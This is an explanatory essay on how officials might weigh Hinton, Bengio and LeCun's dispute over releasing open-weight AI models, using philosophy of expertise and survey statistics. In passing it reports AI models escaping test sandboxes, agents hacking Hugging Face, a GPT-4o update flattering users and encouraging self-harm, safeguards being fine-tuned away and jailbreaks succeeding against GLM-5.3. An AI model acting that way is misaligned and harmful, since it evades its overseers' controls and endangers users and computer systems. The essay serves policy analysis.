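# How policymakers should weigh prominent AI scientists who disagree about openness

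## What the scientists disagree about

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and users reach it through an app or connect their own software to it through a programming interface (API). Leading AI scientists disagree about whether developers should release their most powerful models openly. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn against it, while Yann LeCun defends it. Officials have to decide anyway. In July 2026, for example, Washington was debating limits on Chinese open models. Few officials can judge the technical arguments themselves, and philosophers who study expertise call people in that position novices.

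### Weights and ways of releasing them

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without repeating that spending and without the developer's help or knowledge. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of new examples to change its behavior.

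Developers can share a model to many degrees. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed, describe a range that runs roughly like this:

| Option | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
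| Access by API | Send it requests from their own software | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| Fine-tuning by API | Also adapt it to their needs | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify it | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code | Also study how the developer trained it | BigScience's BLOOM, with limits on use |

Full open source matches the last row of the table but has no limits on use. Many people call any downloadable model "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey by Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The weights matter most for risk, because they are enough to run and alter the model. Licences add little protection. Meta's terms for its Llama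 models prohibited military use, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted the models anyway.

### Why a release is permanent

A developer cannot take back a model's weights once others have downloaded them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Later that year it released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, which people now download more than three million times a month. If testers found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not remove the faulty copies people already had.

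Websites that host models, such as Hugging Face, can take one down. Bengio and colleagues count that as a significant barrier to casual misusers, though a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. The choice therefore runs in one direction, since a developer can open a closed model next year and can never close an open one. (Closed weights could also escape through theft. As of December 2025 nobody had publicly documented a case.)

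Safeguards can be removed for a related reason. The developer of a closed model filters requests and answers, bans users who abuse the service, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave out the filters and fine-tune away the refusals. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have been tuned to disable safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken safety training.

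The most promising remedy so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model learns less of it. According to Bengio and colleagues, this can resist hostile fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. Casper and colleagues still expect enough fine-tuning on enough data to undo any safeguard, and think the realistic aim is to make this laborious.

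Hardly any of this is in dispute, yet people who accept all of it reach opposite conclusions about openness. Casper's co-authors include Bengio and a researcher at Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. Tse's co-authors include staff of Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its leading models, and their framework treats irreversibility as a defining feature of open release.

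### The arguments on each side

Some research requires a model's weights, most clearly interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on open weights for some of its safety work, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, said in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* (2024) that companies often retire old closed models, after which nobody can repeat the studies that used them.

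The commercial argument for openness is that it increases competition. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but many can adapt an open one for a minority language or medical notes and run it on their own machines, keeping private data in-house. Open models can also be far cheaper to use. On security tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for the open DeepSeek V4-Pro.

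Openness also lets outsiders who have the weights check a developer's claims about a model and attack it with the same tools a criminal would use. Having more testers makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find a flaw.

Defenders of computer networks can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model, to help protect itself during a security breach. According to the article, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the article replied that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week.

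Narayanan and Kapoor called the concentration of power in a few technology companies perhaps the biggest danger of AI. They called open models an antidote because such models lower the barriers to entry. The same reasoning applies to countries that would otherwise depend on foreign suppliers.

But open models can be misused, as image generators already have been. Narayanan and Kapoor, who otherwise thought the alarm about open models was overdone, acknowledged this. People have widely used offshoots of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. When users made such pictures of Taylor Swift with a closed Microsoft model, the company quickly fixed the problem, but nobody can do that for the copies of Stable Diffusion.

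A second worry is that no one monitors how people use open models. The provider of a closed model can notice a suspicious pattern of requests, trace it to an account and block the account. The developer of an open model can't see how people use it once they have downloaded it, so the developer may never learn that it was used in a crime. Users of open models can also remove the markers that identify text or images as machine-made.

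Developers cannot recall a model once they have published it, which makes each of these problems harder to correct, and tests before release may miss a dangerous ability. A developer who waits a year can still publish, but waiting also prevents some research and products, and it achieves little if a competitor releases a similar model in the meantime.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The dispute matters in practice because the best open models are months, not years, behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a composite index of abilities. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true lag could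 be longer, because developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other measures of the gap between open and closed models give different results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated in May 2026 that open models had trailed by four months on average since January. Its October figure for hacking and other cybersecurity skills was six to seven months, though Mantell and Stewart (2026), reporting it in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. In July, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, had found a smaller gap in cybersecurity than overall. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from the previous December overall and from February on cybersecurity. The size of the gap therefore depends on the test as well as the model, and officials should ask what any figure measures.

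The gap between closed and open models matters for policy because it gives defenders time to prepare. While only closed models have a given level of skill at finding software vulnerabilities, defenders can use them to fix vulnerabilities before the same skill is available without safeguards. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the gap in cybersecurity was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

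### Facts, forecasts and values

Whether developers should release the weights of powerful AI models is at least three questions, and scientific standing counts for a different amount in each. Much of the public debate treats them as one question that a scientist gets either right or wrong.

Scientists disagree partly about present facts, especially how much a particular model helps an attacker. This is called marginal risk, the risk to society that a release adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed the evidence on language models and found very little sign of marginal risk. They cited an experiment by RAND, a research institute, in which people planning a simulated biological attack did no better with AI models than with the internet alone.

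That finding was about the models of the time. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested a newer Z.ai model that can build complete cyberattacks by itself, in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. The researchers concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors can do, while also helping defenders. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has an interest in that answer, but others can run their own tests, and have. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The experiment shows what the model can do, but how much it adds depends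 on what attackers could already do without it, and at what price.

Comparing each release only with the one before can hide a trend. If each of seven successive releases raises attackers' success by 10 per cent over the previous one, every step looks small, but together they nearly double it (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95). For this reason, OpenAI's own study of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), recommended looking at absolute risk as well, though it judged the model's marginal risk small.

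Scientists' views deserve real weight on testable questions like these, because specialists know how to design the tests and rivals can repeat them and expose mistakes. But a famous scientist's expertise is narrower than their reputation suggests. Someone who invented a method for training neural networks may know little about how criminals break into a hospital's computers.

It is harder to forecast how capable models will be in two years and whether open ones will have caught up. In June 2026 Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended a trend line on one benchmark and found that the gap between open and closed models would vanish on about that date. Its author did not believe the result and went on to check 18 benchmarks. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on his index. Extrapolation can also underestimate open models' progress.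 In July AISI would not predict whether open models would repeat the leap in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. By October the open model GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, close behind the two closed models' 165 and 162.

AI scientists bring useful knowledge to forecasts about AI, such as which methods are nearing their limits. But these forecasts also depend on investment, the supply of chips, and whether Chinese companies keep publishing their weights, and expertise in machine learning gives no special insight into those. No one can check a forecast before policymakers have to decide. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that its contributors differ on how fast capabilities will improve and how severe the risks may become. An expert's past predictions are a better guide to the reliability of their forecasts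 than the prizes they have won.

The remaining disagreement is about values, most sharply about how much concentration of power to accept for the sake of safety. Two officials could agree that a release would slightly raise the yearly chance of a serious cyberattack and would free hundreds of firms and universities from dependence on three suppliers. One could still allow it and the other forbid it, and no computer scientist could show that either was mistaken. The burden of proof is also a question of values. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open advanced models only on credible evidence that the risks are manageable, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor asked for evidence of harm before governments restrict anything. Officials can use evidence to determine which of these conditions a model meets, but not to decide which condition to impose.

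Scientists can still correct factual mistakes behind a value judgement. For example, Tse and colleagues expect that mainly well-resourced actors will be able to misuse the largest open models, because these models need so much computing power. That requirement presumably also limits how far such models spread power to small users. Otherwise, a scientist's ranking of the dangers deserves about as much weight as any other thoughtful citizen's.

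Scientists' public statements rarely separate factual claims, predictions and value judgments. A scientist who says a model is "too dangerous to release" is making a claim about what attackers gain from it today, predicting what they will do with it, and judging that the harm outweighs the benefits of openness. An official can ask the scientist to state each part separately and weigh each on its merits.

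Where officials cannot check a claim themselves, they can look at how the most eminent experts divide, what surveys of the wider field show, how earlier warnings and formal forecasts turned out, and who employs or pays the people giving advice. They can also look at how legislators and official panels have dealt with the same dispute.

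## Hinton and Bengio against LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that underlies today's AI models. Hinton is an emeritus professor in Toronto and Bengio a professor in Montreal. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when the dispute began and now has his own company in Paris, AMI Labs. The three have been friends for decades and know one another's work well, so ignorance doesn't explain their split over open models. Hinton and Bengio are on one side and LeCun is on the other, but how much weight officials should give that majority depends on what exactly the three disagree about and how each came to his view.

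### What they have said about open release

Hinton began arguing against open models in 2023, weeks after he left Google. After a lecture in Cambridge, he told Tech Monitor that open source "enables more crazies to do crazy things". He thought it might be better for a few big companies, preferably in several countries, to develop the technology and be required to check its safety.

Hinton's best-known remark came on 9 February 2024, at a conference in Toronto, where he said that open-sourcing big models "is like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio ...", a chain of electronics shops. Balakrishnan and McIntyre (2024), in *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says*, report that he had given up on slowing AI because too much money was pushing the other way, and that he wanted regulators to focus on closing off the models. That August he called publishing model weights "crazy", as Buntz (2024)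 reports in *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI*. He argued that training a large model can cost upwards of $100 million, far more than most criminal gangs could spend, but that a gang only has to fine-tune the weights once the developer publishes them.

Bengio and LeCun debated AI safety and openness on Facebook in 2023. VentureBeat reports that LeCun started the exchange by calling on a "silent majority" of AI scientists to speak up about their trust in the technology. Bengio replied that nobody yet knows how to design AI that is both powerful and safe, and he likened open-sourcing powerful systems to handing out dangerous weapons. LeCun rejected the comparison, arguing that people design weapons to do harm and AI to enhance human intelligence. He wanted engineers to design for safety instead of imagining catastrophes. Bengio conceded that no policy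 would eliminate the risk, but thought that restricting access would reduce the harm.

LeCun's arguments for openness concern power and misuse. On power, he wrote in another 2023 exchange, which VentureBeat also covered, that some technology leaders sincerely feared AI but had a superiority complex that led them to think they could safely build it and the public could not. On misuse, he argued on X that if AI can help criminals, it can also help the people who defend against them. He added that someone who saved a little time by asking a language model about bioweapons would still need to know how to do the difficult laboratory work.

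Bengio restated his view in April 2026, after Anthropic had given a small group of American companies access to Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. He told Fortune that open models could become a greater danger than Mythos, because anyone can strip out their safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, also reports that he still said open systems offer transparency and democratic benefits. He didn't want to leave the decision to Anthropic either, and asked why private individuals should decide the fate of everyone else's infrastructure. He proposed a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration and an agreement with China.

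In August 2026 Hinton shared a stage in Las Vegas with Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li. Ng co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and Li, a Stanford professor, created ImageNet, the image collection that helped start the deep learning boom. Buntz (2026) reports in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* that Ng accused leading AI companies of stoking fear to get laws passed against open-weight models. Ng had already written in 2023 that exaggerated talk of extinction might let lobbyists suppress open source. Hinton talked mainly about regulation and about AI systems escaping human control. He agreed that financial motives influence the debate but thought there was still "a lot to worry about".

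Li called the choice between open and closed a false one. She pointed to nuclear physics, where scientists publish most of their research while governments tightly control uranium. Hinton had also used a nuclear comparison, likening the weights to bombs. Under Li's comparison, an official would have to work out whether a given model's weights are more like the journal articles or the uranium, and the answer could differ between models.

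### Where they part

The deepest disagreement is about how capable AI will become, and how soon. In 2023 Hinton said he had expected AI to overtake human intelligence in 50 to 100 years but now expected it in five to 20. The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology’s risk to jobs* quotes him in August 2026 estimating "the next few to 20 years" and adding "probably less". On the same stage, Ng said that people know far more than AI about their own work and lives, and that he saw no plausible path for AI to close that gap for many decades. In 2023 LeCun said that superhuman AI was not imminent and would not resemble current language models.

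LeCun's second denial rests on a technical dispute about language models. LeCun and Li think a system can't understand the world from text alone and must also perceive things and reason about causes. In an interview with Jany Hejuan Zhao, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), Hinton partly agreed. He said vision and the ability to handle objects would make learning much more efficient. But he thinks a system could in principle learn how the world works from enough text, and that language models already build crude models of it. He said that a language model taught a great many moves in a game, without being shown the board, will in effect learn a model of the board.

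If LeCun is right that the abilities of language models will level off, a company that publishes a model's weights gives the public something useful and limited. Hinton's view implies that companies that get used to publishing weights now will eventually publish something much more dangerous.

They also disagree about control, and have drawn opposite lessons from the same events. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported that some of their models had escaped from sandboxes, the isolated environments used to test them. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Hinton described the escapes as AI systems doing things that people did not intend. IBTimes UK's *'We Can't Outthink Them'* (2026) reports his warning that developers are creating "new kinds of beings" whose goals will become harder to predict. LeCun said he had "zero concerns". According to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin,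 2026), he thought the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, in badly designed sandboxes.

LeCun's diagnosis may well be correct, but it does little to support open release. If the richest laboratories build sandboxes that leak, many people who download an open model will build worse ones or none at all. He could answer that containing software is ordinary engineering, which will improve with practice and spread. That is a reasonable hope, but developers have already published weights that people can use before those improvements arrive.

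Much of the argument about misuse doesn't depend on superhuman AI. Hinton's criminal gang needs only a model that is good at breaking into computers, and Anthropic's researchers found that the open model GLM-5.3 can already build complete attacks. At the August panel, Hinton cited a University of Toronto project in which researchers used language models to make, at very little cost, a new kind of computer worm that finds new security flaws instead of looking for the same one each time. LeCun replies that defenders get the same tools, but the strength of that reply depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from them.

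The two camps are closer than they sound on the power of large companies. Ng and LeCun fear that regulation will hand the technology to a few firms. Bengio objects to one firm deciding who may use Mythos, and Hinton said at the panel that nobody should leave AI regulation to Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. They differ mainly on the remedy, with Hinton and Bengio trusting public oversight and Ng and LeCun trusting wide distribution.

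### Five kinds of evidence for a novice

An official who can't assess these premises has a problem that the philosopher Alvin Goldman analysed in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between rival experts:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
2. the agreement of other experts with one side or the other;
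3. the opinion of people qualified to judge expertise, which includes degrees and prizes;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their past records.

Goldman distinguished esoteric statements, which only specialists can assess, from exoteric ones, which a novice can check. Almost every step in Hinton's argument about cost is exoteric. Training is expensive, fine-tuning is cheap, and publishing the weights spares criminals the expensive part. An official can follow these steps and see that they leave out the marginal risk. Whether text alone can teach a machine about space and causes is an esoteric question, and listening to the scientists will not make an official competent to settle it.

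Goldman thought that a novice who can't follow the substance of a dispute still has some reason to trust an expert who keeps answering objections over one who keeps evading them. He was wary of this inference, because a smooth reply may show only practice in debating. The method is also hard to apply to public exchanges about AI. LeCun gave no argument that an official could test when he called Anthropic's chief executive "deluded", and Hinton gave none with his Radio Shack comparison until he explained the costs.

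Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for related work, so it gives officials no reason to favour one over another. Hinton also won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, but for his work on neural networks, which nobody in this dispute questions. Interests and past records can distinguish rival experts better than prizes can, though both need careful checking. Officials can also consider how many other experts agree with each side, but they should first ask whether those are the right experts to count.

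### Whose field is it?

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), Nathan Ballantyne, another philosopher, described a common habit among distinguished experts of passing judgement in fields where they lack the evidence, the skills or both. They may not notice the mistake because they are still as confident as they were in their own field. Ballantyne thought the danger especially great with "hybridized questions", which no single field can answer alone.

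Whether to publish a powerful model's weights is a question of this kind. Its parts belong to different specialists:

| Question | Relevant field | Standing of the three laureates |
|---|---|---|
| Can users remove a model's safeguards? | Deep learning | Experts |
| How capable will models become? | Deep learning, with economics for the investment | Experts on part of it |
| Do attackers gain more than defenders? | Computer security | Mostly outsiders |
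| Could a model help an amateur make a pathogen? | Biosecurity | Outsiders |
| Does open release limit the power of large firms? | Economics | Outsiders |

The laureates agree most where they are experts. None of them disputes that someone who has the weights can fine-tune away the safeguards. They disagree most over the lower rows of the table, which cover subjects outside their expertise. LeCun's remark about laboratory work is a claim about biosecurity, and Hinton's remark about criminal gangs is a claim about security. On these questions, an official would do better to ask a virologist or someone who investigates ransomware.

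At the August panel, Hinton said that paralegal work was more or less disappearing because AI does it better. Buntz points out that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects paralegal employment to stay flat until 2034. Ng said a chief executive had told him about a survey in which AI had replaced only 1.4 per cent of laid-off workers. That figure is second-hand, but it is close to the result of a Gallup survey, in which 1 per cent of people who had lost their jobs in layoffs blamed AI or automation. Hinton may still prove right, since the Bureau's figure is a forecast. Both men's expertise in neural networks does not help much to settle how AI will affect jobs.

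Ballantyne considered the defence that skills carry over from one field to another, and sometimes they do. A deep learning researcher can tell a security specialist that a model's current weakness is likely to disappear with more training, which the specialist might not know. Experts can also learn from working with people in other fields. Bengio leads the large team behind the *International AI Safety Report*, which has given him unusual access to specialists in security and biology. His judgement in those fields therefore deserves somewhat more weight, as long as he is reporting what the specialists found and not adding to it.

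### Two against one

Suppose the official has narrowed the question to a claim, H, on which all three men have relevant knowledge, for example that models far more capable than today's will exist within ten years. The official starts at even odds. Suppose also that each man is twice as likely to affirm H if it is true as if it is false, and twice as likely to deny it if it is false as if it is true. Each "yes" then doubles the odds (a likelihood ratio of 2), and each "no" halves them.

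If Hinton and Bengio judged separately, their "yes" answers multiply the odds by 2 × 2 = 4, and LeCun's "no" divides the result by 2, giving final odds of 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. If Bengio merely follows Hinton, he would say "yes" after Hinton did whether or not H is true, so his answer has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds are then 2 × 1 ÷ 2 = 1, and the official is back at 50 per cent.

Goldman stated the general condition. Let X be an expert who believes H, and Y another who agrees with X. Y's agreement adds evidence only if

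P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

If X already believes H, Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman called someone who fails this test a non-discriminating reflector. His examples include a guru's devoted followers, who would repeat whatever the guru said, so even ten thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

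Real experts usually fall between these extremes. Suppose Bengio follows Hinton automatically half the time and otherwise judges for himself, affirming H with probability 2/3 if it is true and 1/3 if it is false. Once Hinton has affirmed H, Bengio will agree with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.83 if H is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.67 if it is false, so his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.25.

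| How the second warner reached his view | Likelihood ratio he adds | Final odds | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged entirely for himself | 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Copied half the time | 1.25 | 1.25 to 1 | 56% |
| Always follows the first | 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

If one expert copies another's opinion half the time, the second opinion loses much more than half its value, because the official can't tell whether a given agreement is independent or copied.

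Bengio does not seem to have simply followed Hinton in warning about AI. The Effective Altruism Forum writer jai notes that Hinton went public with his fears in May 2023 and that Bengio published an essay on rogue AI later that month. But by then Bengio had already signed that spring's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Hinton never signed it because he thought a pause was unworkable.

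Hinton and Bengio also give different accounts of how they changed their minds. Hinton stresses that thousands of copies of one digital network can each study different data and then pool what they have learned, which people can't do. Bengio's account is more personal. In an October 2026 open letter to researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) wrote that he had long played down colleagues' warnings out of "motivated reasoning", because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He could not keep doing so after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Someone who gives up a comfortable belief to his own disadvantage provides better evidence than someone who finds reasons for a belief that suits him. A sceptic could reply that a startling product can just as easily frighten people into a mistaken belief.

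However, Hinton and Bengio have worked in the same circles for decades, and they jointly signed a 2023 policy proposal with 22 other experts and letters on a California bill. They also changed their minds at about the same time in response to the same few models, though LeCun saw those models and kept his view. Even if neither copied the other, both could have misread the same evidence, so the absence of copying doesn't show that their judgments are independent. The second warning probably belongs in the middle row of the table, or perhaps a little above it.

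Other philosophers think Goldman was too hard on followers. David Coady argued in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that a novice may often reasonably side with the larger number of experts. Jennifer Lackey argued in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that an expert can rely on someone else's opinion and still use her own judgement, by checking that the source is reliable and watching for signs of error. If Bengio had simply deferred to Hinton, he would have done so after decades of reading Hinton's papers, and he could have deferred to LeCun instead, so an official could still learn something from his choice of whom to trust.

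Goldman's condition can accommodate this objection. If Bengio is good at picking whom to follow, he is more likely to follow Hinton when Hinton is right, so his agreement meets the condition. The objection corrects only the quick inference that Bengio's agreement counts for nothing because he got his view from Hinton. Coady also drew on economists' work on information cascades, which shows how even a large crowd can go wrong. Each newcomer sees what earlier people chose and sensibly sets aside his own weak evidence to join them, and soon a hundred opinions rest on what the first two or three people knew.

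The result also depends on whose opinions the official includes. The Turing committee chose these three for work they did decades earlier, not as a fair sample of opinion on open models. If Ng joins LeCun with a ratio of 2, the odds return to even. The odds are also even if the official trusts LeCun twice as much as each of the others, giving him a ratio of 4. If a ratio of 2 is too generous for any forecast about unprecedented technology, the odds move closer to even. Two independent experts against one, each with ratio r, leave odds of r to 1, so a ratio of 1.1 gives a probability of 52 per cent.

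### Disagreement among equals

Philosophers have also asked what the experts themselves should do. Many defend the equal weight view, which holds that when two equally competent and informed people disagree, each should give the other's opinion as much weight as his own. Adam Elga, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), imagined two equally good judges who disagree about which horse won a close race. Neither has any reason to think that he saw better this time. In David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement: The Good News* (2007), two friends work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. If they have usually been equally accurate, each should now think the other's figure as likely to be right as his own.

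Christensen added that a person must judge the other's reliability without relying on the disputed reasoning. Otherwise anyone could dismiss a dissenter by saying that the dissent proves him unreliable. Officials need this rule too, since they may be tempted to call LeCun careless for not worrying or Hinton an alarmist for worrying.

If Hinton and LeCun accepted the equal weight view and regarded each other as peers, both ought to sound much less sure. Elga argued that two people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many related moral and factual questions, so neither has to count the other as a peer on the subject. Similarly, LeCun thinks Hinton is wrong about language models, timing and control, and may therefore discount his view on open release. This argument may excuse the two scientists' confidence, but it doesn't help an official who has no opinion on the related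 questions and so has no grounds for discounting either man.

Thomas Kelly objected that the equal weight view loses sight of the evidence. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) he considered peers who have both misread their evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 30 per cent, but one of them arrives at 70 and the other at 90. They split the difference and settle on 80. It seems odd that comparing two mistakes could make them reasonable. Kelly concluded that a person should respond to both the original evidence and the fact that a peer disagrees. When one peer has read the evidence correctly and the other hasn't, the first should move less.

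Defenders of equal weight answer that neither scientist can tell from the inside whether he is the one who read the evidence correctly. That reply is strong for the scientists and stronger for officials, who can't read the evidence at all. But Kelly's point still bears on what officials do next, because they can pay people to gather more evidence, and a good test may outweigh any number of opinions. In the October 2026 experiment, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks, which tested part of what Hinton had asserted in 2024. The result should affect the judgment of officials whether they trust LeCun or Hinton.

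### When averaging misleads

Officials who collect probabilities from several experts often just take the average. Statisticians call this the linear opinion pool:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ to pₙ are the experts' probabilities and w₁ to wₙ are weights that add up to 1. With equal weights this is the ordinary mean. If two warners put the chance of some harm at 30 per cent and a sceptic puts it at 3 per cent, the average is 21 per cent. People often treat averaging as the numerical form of the equal weight view, but David Jehle and Branden Fitelson showed in *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?* (2009) that the most obvious ways of making that view precise conflict with the standard rules of probability.

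The average is hard to beat as a rough summary because it keeps any one extreme opinion from dominating. One of its predictable faults is that it counts a repeated opinion twice, as a show of hands does. If Hinton or Bengio had only repeated the other, the average of the two independent opinions would be 16.5 per cent.

Averaging also discards independent evidence. Suppose two experts start at even odds, study different data and each arrive at 70 per cent. Their average is 70 per cent, but each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by 7/3. An official who combined the two findings would get odds of 49 to 9, or 84 per cent. Averaging would be right here only if both experts had looked at the same data.

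The problem with averaging that is most relevant to open models arises when a forecast has several steps. Suppose a worried scientist thinks it 90 per cent likely that open models will become very capable, and 50 per cent likely that serious harm follows if they do. A sceptic gives 10 per cent to each. Their overall chances of harm by this route are 45 per cent and 1 per cent, which average 23 per cent. If an official instead averages each step and then multiplies, the same opinions give 50 per cent × 30 per cent, or 15 per cent.

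If open models do become very capable, an official who still weights the two experts equally would average their remaining estimates, 50 and 10 per cent, and get 30. But the warner gave that outcome nine times the probability that the sceptic did, and so should now get nine times the weight. The better figure is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 46 per cent. An official who looked only at the earlier average of 23 per cent would have missed that the experts disagreed mostly about whether open models would become very capable, which the official could have monitored.

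## What surveys of AI researchers show

Surveys can test whether LeCun's "silent majority" of scientists who trust AI exists, and several teams have sent them to thousands of researchers. The answers suggest that researchers as a group are more optimistic than Hinton or Bengio and more worried than LeCun. Officials can learn much less from the surveys about open weights, because hardly anyone has asked researchers a clear question about them.

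### Sharing models in 2019

In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They invited roughly 3,000 researchers, and 524 (17 per cent) replied. Of those, 84 per cent said that researchers must share a high-level description of their methods every time, but only 22 per cent said the same of the trained model. Fifty-nine per cent wanted institutions to review research for possible harms before publishing it. Academics and industry researchers did not differ significantly, though a sample of this size could miss a modest difference.

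The 22 per cent figure shows that few researchers regarded publishing a model as a duty, but the other 78 per cent did not necessarily oppose the practice. Because of the words "must" and "every time", a researcher who published nearly all her models but would hold back a dangerous one would not be counted in the 22 per cent.

The answers to Zhang's question are also out of date. In 2019 a trained model was usually a by-product of a research paper. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, recounts how that changed. Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had leaked the weights. By July Meta let anyone download Llama 2, and Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek followed with open models of their own. The best open models are now only months behind the closed ones. Zhang's respondents were not thinking of a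 downloadable model that could build a cyberattack, so neither side can cite their answers as support today.

### The people who did not reply

Zhang's survey is a good place to see how much a low response rate can hide. Let r be the share of invited people who reply and p the share of those who say yes. If every non-respondent would have said no, the share in the whole population is

r × p = 0.17 × 0.22 ≈ 4 per cent.

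If every non-respondent would have said yes, it is

r × p + (1 − r) = 0.04 + 0.83 ≈ 87 per cent.

The true share could therefore lie anywhere between 4 and 87 per cent unless the people who didn't reply resemble those who did. The extremes are far-fetched, but if non-respondents were between half and twice as likely as respondents to say yes, the share would still be anywhere between 13 and 40 per cent. The usual margin of error, about 3.5 points either way for 524 answers, doesn't cover this problem because it measures only random sampling variation among people willing to answer.

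The size of the error is

(1 − r) × (respondents' share − non-respondents' share).

The bias from non-response is the share of people who did not reply multiplied by the difference in opinion between them and those who did. At a 17 per cent response rate that share is 0.83, and doubling the response rate would only reduce it to 0.66. The difference in opinion matters more, and it can be close to zero even when most people did not reply, provided that the decision to reply has little to do with the opinion in question. Officials should therefore ask what the researchers did to find out who had not replied, as well as how many.

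### What 4,260 researchers worry about

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey so far, from University College London. The team collected 165,226 researchers' names from 43,325 AI papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 on arXiv, a website where scientists share papers, often before a journal has accepted them. They then invited 99,516 of these researchers, chosen at random, to take the survey, which was open for a month in the summer of 2024.

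The survey's reported response rate of 7.6 per cent counts all 7,595 people who started it. Only 5,318 finished it, or 5.3 per cent, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3 per cent. Among respondents, 77 per cent worked in universities or research organisations. The questions were in English, and only 8 per cent of those who gave a country worked in China, whose companies publish many of the leading open models.

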